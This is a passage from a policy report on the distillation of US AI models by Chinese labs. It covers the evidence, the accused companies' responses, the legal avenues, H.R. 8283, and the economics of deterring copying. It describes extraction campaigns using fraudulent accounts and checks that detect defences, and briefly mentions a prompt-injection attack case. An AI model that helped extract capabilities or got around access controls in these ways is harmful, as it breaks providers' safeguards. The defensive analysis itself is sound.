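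Most importantly, the 0.2% covers only the theft of hidden reasoning. A copier can still collect the final answers and the summaries. OpenAI tested how much the summaries reveal by training two copies of the same student model on a strong teacher model's programming and defensive security work. One copy was trained with summaries of the teacher's reasoning and the other with the full reasoning. OpenAI then gave both a little reinforcement learning. The table shows their scores on two security tests at the longest reasoning length allowed, about 520,000 tokens by OpenAI's weighted count.

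| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries (%) | Trained on full reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6 | 38.4 |

The full reasoning was clearly more useful here. Javaheri and colleagues found that small students learned about as much from summaries when reinforcement learning followed, but they tested only mathematics. In OpenAI's experiment, reinforcement learning narrowed the gap on one test and widened it on the other. The advantage of full reasoning also depended on how much the students could write. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench, while the one trained on full reasoning scored 13.6%. Hiding the reasoning therefore seems to protect some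 of the most valuable skills, but a provider can't assume that a student learns little without seeing it.

OpenAI also looks for connections between accounts to find whole campaigns. It bans between thousands and tens of thousands of accounts a week, a number that rose sharply over the summer. The rise could mean that OpenAI is getting better at finding copiers, or that banned copiers are coming back with new accounts. Knowing how long an account survives and what its replacement costs would help distinguish the two.

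### The US agencies' advisory

The US government made its most detailed accusations in September 2026, in a joint advisory by the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that these companies took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They call distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy for developing AI, not a supplement to it.

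The agencies recommend three immediate actions, none of which is watermarking. The first is for companies to look for suspicious prompts, accounts and networks. One sign is a subscription used far more than its price would suggest. The agencies report that Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers, which makes each answer cheaper. A subscription used to its limit from the first day might belong to such a team, or to an enthusiastic customer with an automated coding agent.

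The agencies next recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, to make copying less worthwhile. Experiments so far support this only modestly, and the defence that Ngo and Chattopadhyay tested worked well only when it altered most of the copier's answers. The agencies also warn that the copiers use sophisticated quality checks to detect such defences. An honest customer has no reason to run these checks, so one mistaken for a copier might rely on a worse answer without ever learning of the suspicion.

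The agencies also want model providers, cloud companies and resellers to compare their records. This perhaps has the best chance of helping, because a campaign that looks like ordinary use on each service may look very different when the records are combined.

### Teachers that came out after their student

Outsiders can't inspect the evidence behind the advisory, but they can check whether its dates make sense. NSA, CISA and FBI write that DeepSeek distilled twelve US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. By 29 January, Fortune (2025) was already covering OpenAI's suspicions that DeepSeek had used its models. Here is when ten of the twelve became available:

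| US model | Release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | April 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

Eight of these ten came out after R1, so DeepSeek can't have used them to train R1, the model that made it famous. The other two, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't match the exact name of any OpenAI model.

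The agencies may have meant later versions. DeepSeek released an updated R1 in May 2025 and several updates to V3 that year, and some of the listed models came out in time to contribute to those updates. But either the period or the list must still be wrong, because nobody could have distilled Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 through a public service by mid-2025.

The entry for MiniMax has a similar problem. The agencies write that it distilled Gemini 3 Pro, among others, to improve its M2 model, but M2 came out in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November. Again, they may have meant an update to the model. They also list GPT-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, but OpenAI had published that model's weights for anyone to download and use, so distilling it required neither a false account nor permission.

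This suggests that the agencies didn't check the details carefully, so readers have reason to be more cautious about the claims in the advisory that they can't check. It doesn't rule out that the companies copied US models. GPT-4o, for example, was available well before R1.

### What the accused say

DeepSeek has denied part of the accusation. In a supplement to a *Nature* paper on R1, quoted by GMT8 Press, DeepSeek said that V3's base model learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books. It also said that it "did not intentionally" include synthetic data from OpenAI in the last phase of that training. DeepSeek clarified what data it had used after reviewers asked for more detail, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

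This denial covers the base model but not the later fine-tuning, when a developer would normally train on a teacher's answers. It concerns OpenAI and doesn't mention Claude. Because of the word "intentionally", it also doesn't rule out training on ChatGPT answers that people had posted on web pages. Arámburo and Dey report in *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* that DeepSeek did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters when OpenAI repeated its accusations in a memo to Congress in February 2026.

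The Chinese government has disputed the accusations in public but taken a softer line in private. In April 2026 the White House accused mainly Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns. Its technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the campaigns let those entities release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reports. But when US officials raised the issue at a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, though they made no concrete commitments. A US official described the exchange to Reuters, whose investigation appears in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown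 rivals* (2026).

Some Chinese academics see a political purpose behind the accusations. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai presents them as part of a new round of US technology controls. Anthropic itself argues that the copying strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China. A political interest doesn't make an accusation false, but it is a reason to ask for evidence.

### How much distillation explains

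The best evidence from outside the accusing companies comes from Chinese documents. For the investigation in AsiaOne, Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model, and using the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. An earlier Reuters investigation, which MyJoyOnline carried in July 2026, found that researchers linked to the Chinese military also widely distilled US models.

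These authors had no reason to invent the practice, so their papers are good evidence that it is common in China. The papers don't show that China's leading models depend on it, because a university project with 10,750 examples is very different from a secret campaign with millions of exchanges. Distillation is also common outside China. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, a researcher at the US institute Ai2 writes that the institute's Olmo models learned partly from closed models, and that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese ones.

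Reuters' sources disagreed about how much distillation matters. A US official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, lists distillation, industrial espionage and efforts to obtain more computing power as ways for China to catch up. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) mainly asks policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before they impose new restrictions.

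The number of exchanges doesn't show how much distillation contributed to a model. Anthropic attributed less than 1% of the exchanges it counted to DeepSeek, but those included grading, in which a short reply can influence a student model more than a long essay on a subject it already knows. It's also hard to divide the credit when several causes strengthen one another. Suppose a model scores 40 on a test. Better engineering alone would raise the score to 55, distillation alone to 50, and both together to 80. Distillation then adds 10 points if it comes first and 25 if it comes after the engineering. The US official and the Chinese developers could agree on all four scores and still disagree about which factor was more important.

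### Whether exposure stopped the copying

Being publicly accused apparently didn't deter Moonshot, and publicity about other companies' campaigns apparently didn't deter Alibaba. Anthropic publicly accused Moonshot in February 2026. If OpenAI's attribution is correct, people working for Moonshot were extracting reasoning from OpenAI's models five months later. In late June, Anthropic also accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models, according to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026).

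This test is imperfect, because nobody knows how much copying would have happened without the disclosures. Some companies may have quietly stopped or reduced their campaigns. Providers also see only the copying they detect, so a campaign that disappears from their records may have ended or become better at hiding. Still, the companies had little to lose, because the accounts were replaceable and the accusations brought publicity but no immediate penalty. A watermark test that makes the accusation more certain would therefore change little unless it also makes a serious penalty more likely.

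### What an outsider could check

Anthropic writes that it published its disclosure to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome, but the post contains only totals and descriptions. Publishing the underlying records would expose customers' data and help copiers avoid detection. An independent examiner could instead inspect the records confidentially and check how Anthropic decided which exchanges were copying, how many innocent accounts fit the same pattern, and whether the metadata could have come from an impostor.

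Agreement between providers makes their reports somewhat more credible. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all reported large copying campaigns, and a mistake in one company's detector wouldn't explain the others' findings. But the companies share information about suspects, so when two of them name the same laboratory, they may be relying on the same clue.

Even complete records would end when the answers left the provider's servers. Only the laboratory knows which answers it discarded, which ones it trained on, and how good its model would have been without them. A provider could roughly estimate how much the answers helped by training an openly available model on those it believes a copier collected and measuring the improvement. OpenAI's comparison of summaries with full reasoning was a similar experiment, but it used answers that OpenAI generated for the purpose. Repeating it with the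 answers from a real campaign would show how much a model can learn from such a collection, and the examiner could check the result without learning how the provider had found the copier.

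## What the law can do with proof of copying

Even if an independent examiner confirmed that a company had copied a model, the company would have little reason to stop unless a penalty followed. A copier that weighs costs against benefits will hold back only if

$$G < P(\text{detected})\times P(\text{attributed})\times P(\text{enforced})\times L$$

Here G is the copier's expected gain, L is what a penalty would cost it, and the probabilities are the copier's own estimates.

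Suppose, with invented figures, that copying would save a company $50 million and a penalty would cost it $500 million.

| Situation | Detected | Attributed | Enforced | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 80% | 2% | $4 million |
| Perfect detection | 100% | 80% | 2% | $8 million |
| Perfect detection and attribution | 100% | 100% | 2% | $10 million |
| Better enforcement only | 50% | 80% | 30% | $60 million |

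A watermark that exposed every copy would add only $4 million to the copier's expected loss, leaving an expected net gain of $42 million. If the chance of enforcement rose to 30%, copiers would lose money on average, even if the chance of detection stayed at 50%. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* describes Chinese laboratories as having a high expected benefit and "near-zero expected cost".

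A better watermark might also raise the chance of enforcement, because strong evidence could make a court or government more willing to act. How much it helps depends on what the accuser has to prove.

### Broken terms of service

Distillation is not illegal in itself, as AsiaOne notes, so a provider has to sue under its contract or under laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. OpenAI's terms restrict using its answers to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict training competing systems without permission. To win a claim for breach of contract, the provider generally has to show that the defendant accepted the terms and broke them, and that the breach caused harm.

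A watermark match would help most with a claim for breach of contract, because the provider's terms restrict training on its answers and account records show only that someone collected them. But a company that bought access through a reseller, or downloaded chatbot answers that someone else had posted, may never have accepted those terms. The provider would therefore still need account records that lead to the defendant. It might also struggle to prove much harm. If the copier paid for its answers, the provider would have to show a further loss, such as customers who left for the copy.

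Copyright law might block the claim. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the social network X's claims against Bright Data, which had scraped users' public posts. X didn't own the posts, and the judge held that federal copyright law barred X from using its terms to control copying of them. A copier could make a similar argument about answers that the provider doesn't own.

### Trade secrets and reverse engineering

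The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner must show that someone obtained the secret by improper means, such as theft or misrepresentation, or used it knowing it had been obtained that way. Reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it functions, doesn't count as improper. For example, a manufacturer may buy a rival's coffee machine and take it apart to learn how it works.

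It is disputed whether distillation counts as reverse engineering or theft. legallayer, in *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, argues that the reverse-engineering exception protects people who own a product outright, whereas an API customer only has a conditional licence to use the answers. Using false accounts would strengthen the provider's case, because it involves misrepresentation.

The provider would also have to identify a trade secret that the copier took. The copier never obtains the model's weights, which are secret, and the provider sells the answers to any customer who accepts its terms. Just Security calls it a "novel question" whether systematically extracted outputs qualify as trade secrets. Providers get a little help from *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which a federal appeals court held that a large collection of insurance quotes could be a trade secret even though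 anyone could look up a single quote on a public website.

A watermark match would show that a student model had learned from the provider's text, but not that the text was secret or that the copier obtained it improperly. Hidden reasoning would qualify as secret more easily than ordinary answers, because providers try to keep customers from seeing it. If a provider marked that reasoning with a separate key, a match for that key would suggest that the student had learned from text no customer was meant to have. The student's developer could still have found the text in a dataset leaked by someone else.

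Courts have had little opportunity to settle these questions. According to the Rutgers Institute for Information Policy and Law, OpenEvidence sued the Canadian company Pathway Medical in February 2025 for misappropriating trade secrets and breaking a contract, among other claims. OpenEvidence alleged a "prompt injection attack", which uses carefully written requests to make a model disregard its instructions. The case concerns extracting information from an AI system, which is related to distillation but doesn't have to involve training a student model. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, by Beck Reed Riden, a law firm that handles such disputes, still describes the law on distillation as unsettled.

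### Copyright and computer access

Copyright is probably the weakest basis for a claim. The provider must own the copyright in whatever the defendant copied, and US copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). Many of a model's answers may therefore have no copyright owner. If anyone contributed enough to count as the author, it would more likely be the customer who wrote the prompts, who in this case is the copier. OpenAI's terms have also assigned the customer any rights the company has in an answer. A watermark match could therefore show where the text came from even if the provider has no copyright to enforce.

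The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database for money had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, though not for that purpose. By the same reasoning, a customer who trains a rival model on answers from an account opened honestly has probably broken a contract but not this law.

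A copier that uses false identities to get around a ban is in a weaker legal position. Just Security suggests that computer-access charges may fit such campaigns better than trade-secret charges. A watermark would add little, because the offence concerns how the copier gained access, not what it later did with the answers. Login records, payment details and network addresses would matter much more. Even with good evidence, US prosecutors would struggle to enforce an indictment against someone in China.

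### The White House memorandum

Governments have other ways to impose penalties, but the first US measures were mostly defensive. On 23 April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued NSTM-4, a memorandum to the heads of federal departments and agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the administration's main commitments were to share information with US companies about the copiers and their tactics, help the companies coordinate, and develop best practices with them. It would also "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable.

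NSTM-4 imposes no penalty and sets no standard of evidence. In it, the White House alleges industrial-scale copying but names no companies (Defense One, 2026). Michael Kratsios, who wrote it, acknowledges in a passage quoted by Asia Times that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lawfare doubted that the plan would frighten China's laboratories.

The day after the memorandum, the State Department reportedly told US diplomats to warn other governments about copying by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and it sent a formal message to Beijing. Government Executive (2026) reports that in June a presidential memorandum directed senior defence and intelligence officials to work with companies on preventing the theft and copying of advanced models.

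### The bills in Congress

A bill in the House of Representatives, H.R. 8283, would go further. U.S. Congress' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced by two representatives on 15 April, defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The querying must also get around access controls, use fraudulent or unauthorised credentials, or break terms that specifically forbid training on the outputs.

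The bill would let officials infer the purpose of the queries from all the circumstances, including their volume and timing, a focus on particular capabilities, the coordinated use of several accounts, and whether the queries match another model's development timeline. Anthropic published much the same evidence about MiniMax. The bill doesn't mention watermarks, but its list allows other evidence. It also doesn't require anyone to test a finished student model, so the government could name a copier from the provider's records alone.

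The State Department would have 180 days to determine which foreign companies had carried out such attacks, and would then publish a list of attackers. A committee of officials would decide by majority vote whether to add companies to the Entity List, a trade blacklist that restricts their access to US technology. The President could also freeze their property under US jurisdiction.

The Entity List vote would cover only attacks after the first assessment, so a company could avoid that penalty by stopping. Deterrence requires this, since a company that faces the same penalty whatever it does has no reason to change. The President could also choose whether to freeze a company's property, and this power covers earlier attacks too. Just Security defends this discretion, arguing that the President can bargain by offering to withhold sanctions if the copying stops. But a copier may expect the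 President to drop the penalty in exchange for something unrelated to AI.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill 43 to 0 in April, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that carrying it out would cost $35 million through 2031. The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen urged Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026).

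In August, four senators from both parties introduced a bill with a similar aim, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which went to the Senate Banking Committee. In October, another bipartisan group proposed that NIST, the US standards agency, develop federal guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

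Critics of H.R. 8283 worry about its standard of proof, according to the Taiwanese news article *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026). They argue that a breach of terms of service is a poor basis for federal sanctions, because the terms are private contracts that companies can change often. They would prefer a test that requires both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also object that the public list could rest on AI companies' own disclosures, without independent checks, and want Congress to require a public summary of the evidence against each company on it.

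Watermark results would suit such a summary because an independent laboratory with the key could repeat the test without seeing customers' records. Repeating the test would also offer some protection against false accusations, as long as the provider had fixed its key before the alleged copying.

### Penalties that wait on politics

The government can put a company that copies a model on the Entity List without a new law. According to Just Security, officials need only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. This is a much lower standard than a court would apply.

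| Measure | Who decides | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal conviction | Usually a jury | Proof beyond reasonable doubt |
| Civil judgment | Judge or jury | More likely than not |
| Entity List | Committee of officials | Reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts |
| Attackers list in H.R. 8283 | State Department with other agencies | A finding by officials, with no stated level of certainty |
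| NSTM-4 | White House office | No standard, and no penalty |

Just Security considers the public record strong enough to list DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. If that is right, lack of proof isn't preventing a listing. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a panel from several agencies had already approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies on national-security grounds, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. As of October 2026, the government had put no company on the list over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Even a certain watermark match wouldn't have removed the diplomatic reason for waiting.

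Companies can also get around a listing. Some listed Chinese technology companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks to continue the restricted business, and others could rent computing power abroad. The Commerce Department has tried to limit such rentals since 19 November, with a licensing rule aimed at Chinese companies that use many advanced US chips abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, and predicts that this interval will grow to a year or more if the company loses all its computing power abroad.

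That would be a heavy loss, but it would do little to deter copying, because the rule applies to Chinese companies whether or not they copy. It might even encourage copying, since a company with less computing power has more to gain from another model's answers.

Technical defences don't depend on a court or on relations with Beijing, and they may already be reducing G, what copiers gain. Z.AI planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed that date. One person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. This is only one anonymous account, and such a large model could be late for many reasons.

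### Who is entitled to complain

Many people in the industry regard distillation as normal. According to Beck Reed Riden, Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models and said it was "standard practice" to use other AIs to validate one's own. In July 2026 China's commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

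Providers also trained their own models on other people's work. Fortune (2026) discussed Anthropic's complaint alongside the company's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, who had accused it of downloading books from pirate libraries. Anthropic agreed to pay about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Musk called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale".

Just Security replies that the campaigns against Claude used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around access restrictions. It adds that authors can sue American AI companies in US courts, while a foreign laboratory may be beyond those courts' reach. It also argues that the US government has a security interest in keeping copied skills out of the Chinese military, however the providers obtained their own data.

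The use of fraudulent accounts is a good reason to treat these campaigns differently from ordinary distillation, but that reason doesn't apply to a paying customer who uses an honest account and breaks only the ban on training. The authors' settlement with Anthropic supports the point about courts, because the company did have to pay. Security concerns might lead a government to act, but they would apply equally to a Chinese laboratory that developed the same skills by itself, so they aren't a reason to call copying unfair.

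The Chinese ministry's comparison is also incomplete, because many Chinese models come with public weights and permissive licences, so distilling them may not require false accounts or special permission. The US government distils models itself, and the Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) argues that Congress should state how distilling a lawfully licensed model differs from fraudulent extraction. A rule that punished deception would be easier to defend than one that let each provider decide which uses of its answers were illegal.

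This dispute matters for deterrence because the US needs other governments' help to reach the many resellers that operate outside both the US and China. Those governments may be less willing to help if American companies seem to be doing what they complain about.

### Who has something to lose

Proof is most likely to deter a company with assets and customers in the provider's own country. For example, a US start-up might gain $5 million by copying and lose $50 million if a court punished it. If the chance of detection is 10%, the chance of attribution 80% and the chance of enforcement 60%, the expected loss is $2.4 million, which is less than the gain. A watermark that raised the chance of detection to 50% would raise the expected loss to $12 million and make copying unprofitable.

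A watermark match could help a provider obtain the start-up's training records, even if it didn't prove the whole case. Those records might show directly which answers the start-up had used and where it got them. A US court can order a defendant to hand over such records, but the plaintiff usually has to present a plausible claim first, and vague suspicion may not be enough. In June 2026 a judge dismissed xAI's trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI, which concerned former xAI employees, without letting xAI amend it again, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*.

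H.R. 8283 would not add to the start-up's risk, because its penalties apply only to foreign people and companies. The main threats would be a contract claim and the loss of customers who didn't want to depend on a product that a court might shut down.

A foreign laboratory's risk depends on how much it has within reach of US law. One that needs American chips, investors or customers has a lot to lose, but the decision to punish it may depend more on trade talks than on evidence. Just Security proposes a gradual approach, starting with the Entity List and moving on to sanctions against individual executives, researchers and account resellers if the copying continues. A watermark could help if the government committed in advance to act on a result that independent testers had confirmed. Without that commitment, a foreign laboratory can reasonably expect diplomacy to protect it, as apparently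 happened with DeepSeek in June.

An anonymous group that publishes a copy's weights is the easiest copier to test, because the provider can run the stronger version of the watermark test on those weights. It is also the hardest to punish, because the provider has nobody to sue and can't recall files that thousands of people have already downloaded.

Proof might still deter established companies from hosting the copy or building products on it. But the provider would have little legal basis for demanding that they stop, because they never accepted its terms and it may not own the answers. Any deterrence would come mainly from fear of damage to their reputations or of government sanctions on anyone who used the copy.
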